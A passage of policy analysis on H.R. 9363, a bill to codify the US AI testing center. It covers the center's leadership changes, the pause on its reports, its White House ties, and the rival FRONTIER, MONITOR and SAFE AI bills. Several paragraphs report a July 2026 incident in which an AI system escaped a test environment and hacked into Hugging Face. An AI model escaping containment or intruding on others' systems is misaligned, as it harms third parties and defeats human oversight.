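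In the Commerce Department's milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. The two accounts differ on who made the decision, which matters because the bill would let the secretary of commerce choose the director.

The replacement was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. He had since spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted him calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

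Fall resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason, but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as the center's acting director, and the department expected to announce a successor in the coming weeks. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center still had no permanent leader.

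Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, did not accept the official account. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) cited reporting that the White House had ousted both directors, and asked for the specific justification in each case.

Under the House Science Committee's substitute, the secretary, acting through NIST's head, would appoint the director. The bill would require the director to have suitable experience and qualifications, but it wouldn't set a fixed term or protect the director from removal. When a law doesn't mention removal, the official who appoints someone can usually dismiss them too, although civil service rules protect some appointees. Lutnick could therefore have dismissed Burns under the bill because of Burns's former employer. If the White House made the decision, the president could have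 told Lutnick to carry it out. The qualifications requirement might have kept out an obviously unsuitable successor, but Fall would presumably have met it.

The bill would not have done much about the vacancy either. It sets a three-month deadline for appointing the first director but no deadline for appointing later ones. The federal law that limits how long acting officials may serve covers only posts that need Senate confirmation, and this one would not. Raman could therefore have stayed on indefinitely as the center's acting director, reporting to himself as head of NIST.

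If Congress passed the bill now, Lutnick would at least have to appoint the first director by a deadline, though there would be no penalty for missing it.

### The pause in public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. The pause would last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The directive came amid concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center could still test models and work with other agencies.

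In April the administration asked Congress for money to publish more evaluations of frontier models. But in May, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed its website's description of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why.

Two reports still came out in July, during the pause: NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and its joint report with the British institute on Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, so the officials may have exempted Chinese models, or the center may have obtained permission for these two reports. Nothing similar has appeared since. The center had published very little about American models before June, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how many reports the pause has held back.

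The center still publishes guidance, so it is a little too broad to say, as ABC News did by November, that the center has stopped publishing its research. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, invites comments on a draft until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A tester might measure it by giving one group of novices a chatbot and another only a search engine, then comparing how far each gets with a laboratory task. NIST's news list also includes key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents while training and evaluating models.

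Such guidance helps people run tests, but it doesn't include what the center found when it tested a particular model. A power company deciding whether to use a new model, or a member of Congress wondering whether the model is dangerous, would need those findings to be published.

Congress's questions about the missing reports began before August, the date ABC News gave. On 26 June, the day after the House committee approved H.R. 9363, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote about them to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick, whose department runs the center, received only a copy. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to allow the center's research to be published "to the extent possible".

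Khanna's August letter also cited reports that the center had dropped Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship from its latest publications. The AI Action Plan had told the center to evaluate Chinese models for both and to publish the results "as appropriate". The key findings on GLM-5.2 support those reports, since they cover the model's capabilities, safeguards and security but not propaganda.

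The bill would have offered some protection against the pause. Under its publication clause, the director "may" publish evaluations of American and foreign systems "as the Director determines appropriate", so the decision belongs to the director. The bill would have given Cairncross no power to order a pause, and a director who wanted to publish could have pointed to the law.

But Lutnick, as secretary, could have dismissed that director, and he might not have taken their side. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, in which a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. If so, one of the officials who ordered the pause was helping to run the center at the secretary's invitation. The bill might have delayed the pause while a director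 kept objecting, but a director who agreed with it could have decided that publication was not appropriate.

The bill would not have filled the gap that Khanna identified. It would require the director to evaluate "malign foreign activity" that results from AI systems, which could include propaganda, but the director could keep the findings private.

Another clause, headed "Integrity", requires the center's publications to go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, "as determined practicable and appropriate by the Director". If an official had a report reworded to exaggerate the American lead over China, NIST's reviewers might notice that the data did not support the new wording. However, the director could decide that a full review was impracticable, and the clause doesn't forbid officials outside NIST to request changes. It also applies only to published reports,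 so it would not have helped with reports that the center had to withhold.

The Journal's story appeared thirteen days before the date on the substitute, so the committee had time to deal with this problem.

### A new name and a line to the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was modified on 30 September, and the center had become CAISSI by 12 October.

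If H.R. 9363 had already been law, only Congress could have changed the center's legal name. The administration might still have used another name in public. In September 2025, President Trump authorized the Defense Department to use "Department of War" as a secondary title without changing its legal name. The center's renaming is the event that the bill would most clearly have affected, but the new name made the least difference to the center's work.

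The change in the reporting line was more important. According to Reuters, The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The two reports may describe the same arrangement at different stages. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

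The bill would establish the center "in" NIST, so an administration would need a new law to move the whole center to the White House. Transformer argued in July that codifying the center would help insulate it from political influence and stop a hostile administration from abolishing it. The second claim is well founded, but in 2026 the administration replaced the center's leaders, restricted its publications and drew its staff closer to the White House without trying to abolish it. Agencies often lend employees to the White House, and the bill would not have stopped Lutnick from lending three of the center's employees or stopped the others from reporting to the White House informally.

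### Is it bad for the center to be close to the White House?

Critics quoted by the Associated Press (AP) worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. They also fear that politics could influence decisions on serious matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

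Some evidence supports the second view. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, the center appears to have tested the model in question only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But according to Transformer, the center's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which depended on a contest among officials and business leaders with access to the president.

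Britain's AI Security Institute also shows that a testing office can be close to political leaders and still do credible work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Transformer found that documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American center. The British institute's larger budget and staff probably explain part of the difference.

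The critics have the stronger evidence about publication, though, because the clearest known White House intervention in the center's publishing stopped most of it. The promised benefits have also been slow to appear. Seven months after Lutnick reportedly invited the two White House officials to help run the center, its allocation was still $10 million a year.

Both views can be right, because access to the president's advisers could bring the center's findings to decision-makers while making others less likely to see them. The bill would do more to give the center that access than to make its findings public. The director "shall be included in any interagency process" on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes. The director could also send assessments and recommendations straight to the National Security Council and Kratsios's office without asking Lutnick first.

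These provisions could have helped in June by giving Fall a right to attend formal meetings about Mythos and Fable, although officials could still have settled the matter in informal conversations. They might also apply to the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported in October that the force has no statutory authority. The center's acting director is not among the force's four leaders, but the bill would entitle the center's director to take part if the force counts as an interagency process.

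The bill would give the center's director a direct channel to the White House but not to the congressional committees that oversee the center. If the White House itself told a director to suppress a finding, the director would have no such channel for reporting it to Congress.

### What Congress would learn

Congress would instead get an annual report from the secretary of commerce, due within 90 days of the president's budget. Besides the comparisons with foreign adversaries, the report would have to cover the center's budget, its goals and how it measures progress toward them, its staffing gaps, and its consultations with other agencies.

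Some of the events of 2026 would probably have belonged in such a report. A missing director and the loss of three senior officials are both serious staff gaps. In the section on consultations, the secretary might have mentioned an instruction from Kratsios's office, which the director must consult. The director need not consult Cairncross's office, so the secretary could more easily have left out an instruction from him. Nothing would have required the secretary to explain why Burns left, list the center's completed but unpublished evaluations, or mention the deleted web page.

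The report would also have been slow. A president's budget is due in early February, so the secretary would normally report by early May, almost a year after the June pause. Budd wrote his letter 17 days after reading about the pause in a newspaper. The secretary would have a legal duty to submit the report, whereas he can ignore a letter from a single member. But Congress would be relying on Lutnick's account of events he took part in.

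The secretary would also control the optional study of whether to move the center. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, Defense or State, partly because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with concern for safety. The bill's study would not cover those departments. Moving the center out of NIST could give its head more standing, but would also take it out of an agency with established procedures for reviewing scientific work.

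### An agency that has to publish its findings

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, has much stronger protection. Like the center, it has no regulatory power and can only recommend changes. Under title 49 of the U.S. Code, its members serve five-year terms, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board must publish a report on the facts of each accident it investigates under its main mandate.

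The limits on removal did not stop President Trump from removing the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. The duty to publish may be a better model for the center because it applies no matter who is in charge. Congress could, for example, require the center to publish each evaluation of a released model within 90 days, leaving out classified material, unfixed flaws and developers' confidential information. An official who wanted to suppress a report would then have to get the center to break the law, whereas under the bill as written, persuading or replacing the director would be enough.

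A smaller change would require the secretary to tell both oversight committees, within a few days, why a director had left. That would not have saved Burns's job, but it would have given Congress an official explanation in April. None of the seven amendments that members offered to the substitute on 25 June dealt with the director's tenure or with publication.

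## Is a center without regulatory power enough?

Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, evidently thinks a center without regulatory power is not enough. On 23 July 2026, four weeks after the committee approved H.R. 9363, he introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would impose binding duties on AI developers and let the secretary of commerce suspend a dangerous model. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he said the act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road".

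Someone can therefore support a center without regulatory power and still want regulation. Much of the disagreement is about who should regulate and whether the office that tests models should also be able to punish their developers.

### The case for a center that cannot punish

The Science Committee's Republican majority, which Babin leads, counted the center's lack of regulatory power in the bill's favor. The best argument for this position is that a developer has less to fear from sharing information with a center that can only give advice. A developer knows far more about its own model than any outsider, including which tests went badly and which safeguards its engineers distrust. If the center could impose fines, the developer's lawyers would want to read every document before the center saw it, and engineers might stop writing some of those documents.

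Aviation offers a precedent for collecting safety information outside the regulator. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and air traffic controllers, who were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licenses. The FAA generally does not use those reports to punish the people who file them, but it still regulates the airlines. The precedent therefore supports keeping the center separate from a regulator, but it does not support having no regulator.

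One reply is that companies decide for themselves what to volunteer. They have more reason to share reassuring results than alarming ones, especially just before a release. OpenAI and Anthropic made fixes after the center's tests, but they were willing to cooperate, so their example doesn't show what an unwilling company would do.

The argument about information is also stronger for near misses than for access to models. Often only the developer knows about a near miss in its own laboratory, so others depend on its frankness to learn of it. A law can require access to a model, and testers will notice if they don't get it. The FRONTIER Act would let outside assessors demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems from the largest developers, and would require the assessors to disclose any significant limit on what they saw.

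There is a little evidence on whether binding duties discourage voluntary cooperation. After California and New York passed compulsory rules for frontier developers, three more companies signed agreements with the center. Federal pressure may explain the increase, and neither state punishes companies for what the center finds. Still, compulsory reporting to states evidently did not stop developers from signing voluntary agreements with the federal government.

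### The case for binding duties

Many people who want stronger laws also want to keep the center. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed its relaunch in 2025. On 16 September 2026, it joined groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies in a letter asking Senate leaders to have the government set enforceable safety standards and require independent audits, while leaving states free to go further. The groups called recent voluntary commitments a step forward, but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

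"No industry gets to police itself," said Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat sponsoring one AI safety bill, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office. Her Republican partner on the bill, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

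The best evidence for this position is the incident of July 2026, when an AI system broke out of a test environment. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the system was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI already had an agreement with the center, but H.R. 9363 would not have required it to report the escape to the center or to contain its next model better. A test shortly before release might also come too late for a model that can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

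The other gap is that the government lacks a clear power to stop a dangerous model. When it restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", according to the office of Lieu, a California Democrat. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded with a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems. In August, a group of senators criticized the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" in a letter published by Sen. Adam Schiff's office (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The federal government can evidently restrict a model without a new law, but developers cannot easily predict when it will do so or how to satisfy it.

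A serious practical objection to compulsory testing is that the center may have too few staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a proposed requirement to test new models before release and warns that it "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If the center could not keep up with releases, the government would have to delay harmless models or let some through unexamined. H.R. 9363 would allow 15 experts, about three for each of the roughly five frontier laboratories the institute counts. This is a good reason to give the center more staff before making tests compulsory, but the objection does not apply to a duty to report incidents, which takes far fewer people to administer.

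A weak law could also leave the public worse off than no law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic would be subject to such a law, so its draft is poor evidence of how much regulation is needed.

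### The Great American AI Act draft

H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act both grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. In a Bloomberg Government opinion article the same day, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called Trump's new voluntary review process an important step but noted that many people were asking "whether our laws can keep up".

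Their draft would have written the center into law as part of a wider system. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the codification text came from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, under which the center's director would oversee evaluations of systems from the United States and its competitors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the draft also defined "independent verification organizations", the outside assessors that later bills would depend on.

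In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law. If Congress suspends state laws before federal ones work, there may be a period without working laws at either level.

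Two weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, which would codify the center without overriding state laws. The draft's plan for regulating developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Separating them made the center easier to support, but it also meant that Congress could pass H.R. 9363 and never take up the binding duties for developers.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

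The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give most of the new powers to an under secretary of commerce for AI security, an official appointed by the secretary of commerce. The sponsors' nine-section summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not mention the center at all. A developer's duties would depend on its size:

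- Any company that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to the under secretary within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each year an independent auditor would check whether it had done so.
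- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

The audit checks whether a company follows its plan, while the assessment considers whether the plan is adequate. A company that followed a bad plan perfectly could pass the audit, but the verification organization would be expected to object.

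Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. If an assessor simply multiplied each amount by its probability, a model certain to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass despite a one-in-ten chance of causing $100 billion in damage, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. The under secretary could write stricter requirements for assessments, but under the basic test a very useful model could pass even if it were quite dangerous.

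After a bad assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verification organization what it had done or planned to do about the recommended fixes. The organization would then have seven days to give its opinion of the response. A developer that refused access or failed to reply could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The penalties for very large developers do not expressly cover refusing to make a recommended fix, though the under secretary's rules might address that.

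The bill allows stronger action when the danger is urgent. If a verification organization found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and then with a final order lasting up to 90 days. The secretary could renew the final order on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could also challenge the order in federal court. A developer that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

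GPT-5.6 Sol's escape in July would probably have counted as a loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours, and the under secretary could have demanded a new assessment. But an emergency order would have required a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the July escape Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language to the bill on containing models.

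Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, defended the use of private assessors in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that technology changes too fast for fixed rules and preferred a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The July text would limit that accountability. The under secretary could revoke a verification organization's license, but a licensed organization would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed, unless someone proved that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

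The developer would also choose its own assessor, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to be lenient. To limit this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest and has the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report each year on the assessors' independence. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, with only about five frontier laboratories, having the government do the testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry to do it.

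Obernolte's two bills could conflict as written, though they fit together in principle, with the center measuring risks and the under secretary regulating developers. H.R. 9363 would forbid any federal agency to regulate a developer with information the developer had given the center. If the center learned from a company's documents that its model could shut down a power grid, the secretary of commerce might be unable to base an emergency order on those documents. The secretary would have to get the same facts from a verification organization or through an incident report. Congress could fix this with an exception for emergency orders, but developers might then share less with the center.

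The FRONTIER Act would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers more certainty than they had in June but could rule out a faster improvised response. Officials might still use export law for a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign adversaries, and a court might have to decide whether that was their real reason.

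### The bills of December 2026

By early December, the strongest proposals had moved further from the voluntary approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks.

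The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice, even though the president's June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

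The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs, Maloy and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, would change the center most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let "CAISI", apparently the center under its former initials, require developers to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. They think this would allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. H.R. 9363, as amended, would only have the center test, where practicable, whether AI can do such research.

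| Proposal | Who would test or assess | Would it be compulsory? | What could follow a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The center | No, though it could test public versions without the developer's agreement | A warning or recommendation, but the developer could still release the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private organizations hired by very large developers | Yes | The developer would have to respond, and the secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
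| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | An evaluation system, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Yes, with approval required before release | The government could refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, before internal use or release | The secretary could block release |

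The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If it had applied in July, Hugging Face could presumably have sought compensation from OpenAI. Unlike an emergency order, liability would not depend on officials noticing the danger in time.

Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately. H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Department to establish its center within 60 days, so the more modest bill could at least provide a legal basis for testing while the larger system was being set up.

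In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and impose on AI companies a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. In October, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI regulation that included a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). By then, proposals that otherwise differed widely included federal testing of models.

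### The White House's voluntary alternative

Without a new law, the administration has also asked companies for more than the center's agreements provide. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The December Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the companies that had agreed. They must also form internal safety teams by the same date.

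Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check.

The accord covers companies that the center's announced agreements do not. Meta is on the White House's list but has announced no testing agreement with the center, while Microsoft has announced an agreement but is not on the list. An auditor also does different work from the center. It can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it may not have the classified knowledge to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

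The voluntary accord has the advantage of speed. It should produce auditors within about three months, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would give large developers at least a year after enactment to hire theirs. But a company that missed the White House's deadline would not be breaking the law. The FRONTIER Act would also forbid an auditor and a developer to have a financial interest in each other, and would require the developer to publish a redacted report. The accord could become a useful trial of these arrangements if the companies publish enough for outsiders to compare the results.

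### The case against codifying the center at all

Outright opposition to codifying the center is rare. One objection from the libertarian Cato Institute applies to the bill, although it was not aimed at the center. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a review of Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argued that a federal AI law could help consumers and industry but "must be a unifying, preemptive statute". He called a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". H.R. 9363 does not meet this requirement, because developers would still face different rules in California and New York after it became law.

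But the bill wouldn't add to the patchwork, since it imposes no duties on developers. Standards developed with the center's help might even reduce the confusion if several states adopted them. Londono's objection applies much more strongly to the three December proposals, all of which would create a federal regulator while leaving state laws in place.

A better argument against codification is that it could make later regulation easier. Once the center has a permanent staff, a statutory mission and access to companies' models, a later Congress could add enforcement powers with a short amendment. The SAFE AI Act shows that this is realistic. Someone who thinks federal control of AI development would be a serious mistake therefore has a reason to oppose even a harmless center.

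But leaving the center without a statute would not prevent this. The administration restricted Anthropic's models in June without any new law, and Congress could create a regulator from scratch. Without a competent testing office, officials might make the same decisions with worse information. The argument therefore supports clear limits on what the government may do with the center's findings more than leaving the center without a statute.

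### What evidence would decide between these positions?

The dispute depends partly on facts that the center could collect. The most useful would be how often developers refuse a test, delay it or provide less access than the center requested. If all the leading developers submitted their most capable models in time for a proper test, a legal duty to do so would add little. But a single refusal could matter a great deal even if every other developer cooperated, because the company that refused might have the most dangerous model.

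It would also help to know what happens after the center finds a serious problem. OpenAI quickly fixed ChatGPT Agent, as supporters of a voluntary center would hope. If even one developer released a model despite an unresolved warning about, say, biological weapons, that would be strong evidence that a power to block releases is needed. No such case is public, but that is only weak reassurance because H.R. 9363 would let both the center and the developer keep such a case secret.

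The claim that companies are more open with an office that cannot punish them is harder to test, but state laws make a comparison possible. If developers tell the center about many near misses that they don't report to California, and California's law covers the same kinds of incident, the claim is probably right. If the center learns about near misses from the news, as the public does, the confidentiality that H.R. 9363 offers is doing little to encourage disclosure.

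The House could get some of this evidence if the secretary's annual report also included three totals: how many models the center had asked to test, how many developers had refused or limited access, and how many serious flaws remained when the models were released. Reporting only totals, the secretary would not have to name a company or describe a flaw.

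## What must happen before the bill becomes law?

Both chambers of Congress must pass H.R. 9363 in identical form, and the president must sign it, before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, the bill lapses. With four weeks left, neither chamber appears to have scheduled a vote, and a similar bill got no further than this in 2024.

### The bill's status after the markup

On 18 November 2026, AIP's bill tracker still listed the committee vote of 25 June as the latest action. Modern Action, a website that explains bills to the public, gives the official wording of that action as "Ordered to be Reported", which means that the committee voted to send the bill to the House. A committee normally then files a written report explaining the bill, with a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, and the bill goes on the House's calendar of measures ready for debate. Nearly five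 months after the vote, the Science Committee does not appear to have filed its report.

The delay is only weak evidence of opposition, because committees often take months to file a report. But Babin and Obernolte wanted to settle the funding level before a floor vote, and it apparently remains undecided.

### A vote in the House

The easiest way through the House is suspension of the rules, a procedure for bills with broad support. H.R. 9363 is a natural candidate because its committee approved it 29 to 0. Under this procedure, members debate for up to 40 minutes and cannot offer floor amendments, and the bill passes only if two-thirds of those voting agree. If all 435 members voted, it would need 290 votes, which neither party has alone. The House can pass a bill this way before the committee has filed its report.

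The sponsors would have to put any new funding figure into the text before the vote. Including Obernolte's $100 million a year would be risky, because 146 members could block the bill even if a large majority supported it. House leaders could instead use a special rule, which would let the bill pass with a simple majority but take more floor time. Since those leaders control the schedule, Babin and Obernolte probably need their help more than they need additional votes.

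### The Senate's own bill

H.R. 9363 has no known Senate companion (a bill with the same text). The closest Senate bill is S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on 26 February with Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and John Hickenlooper of Colorado.

Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that S. 3952 would authorize the center to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines with industry. The bill would also create testbeds with the national laboratories, prize competitions for researchers, and a coalition with allies on AI standards and research. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), published by Sen. Todd Young's office, includes a statement from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, welcoming the bill and calling NIST "uniquely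 positioned" to develop the guidance and benchmarks that AI needs.

The additional programs in S. 3952 give senators more to support and more to object to. If the House passed H.R. 9363 first, the Senate could take up that narrower bill instead. At this point in the year, the bill would probably need unanimous consent, under which the Senate passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. If one did, supporters would need several days of floor time and, in practice, 60 votes to end debate.

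### Lieu's version of the center

In April 2026, two months before Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, Lieu proposed writing the center into law in one section of a much larger bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That bill also covers computing power for researchers, deepfakes, whistleblower protection, and AI education. Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, lists the same text under the number H.R. 8516.

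Lieu's section would keep the center's 2025 name and authorize $10 million for fiscal 2027 only. It would expire after six years, one year later than H.R. 9363. NIST's director or a designee would lead the center, and most of the center's activities would be optional. The section's limits on regulation are much the same as H.R. 9363's.

It would also add two protections relevant to problems with H.R. 9363. The first would preserve companies' existing duties to report information to federal and state regulators, which Obernolte's substitute no longer mentions. The second would require confidential and anonymous ways to report violations of NIST's scientific integrity policies. The center's employees could perhaps have used one in June, when White House officials told the center to pause its public reports.

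Lieu's whole bill has little chance of passing in four weeks. But Obernolte could copy either protection into H.R. 9363 before a floor vote without changing the center's role.

### The annual defense bill

Members who cannot get floor time for a bill often try to attach it to one that Congress has to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets Defense Department policy each year. President Trump signed the most recent one on 18 December 2025. It was the 65th in a row, according to *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Wilson, 2025). It contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), including one that requires the Defense Department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses.

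Passing the bill as part of a defense authorization act has a close precedent. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, became law as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. A section on the center would therefore fit in such an act, even though the center belongs to the Commerce Department.

Last year's defense bill passed both chambers by wide margins, but the House passed this year's version, H.R. 8800, by only 216 votes to 214 in July, according to *Congresswoman Kat Cammack Secures Ten Amendments in House-Passed National Defense Authorization Act* (Office of Rep. Kat Cammack, 2026). As of 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with a version that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. After each chamber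 passes its own version, negotiators write a compromise that both chambers must then pass, according to MeriTalk.

It is unclear whether anyone has proposed adding the center to either version of the defense bill. Basumallik and colleagues list autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities among the subjects in this year's committee texts. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July contains many amendments that senators wanted to offer. One, from Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would let companies share information about AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. It would also let them agree to delay a model's release if they first notified the attorney general. Young and Cantwell, the main sponsors of S. 3952, filed an amendment with four other senators that would establish NIST centers for quantum research. Members evidently consider the defense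 bill a suitable place for both AI policy and new NIST centers.

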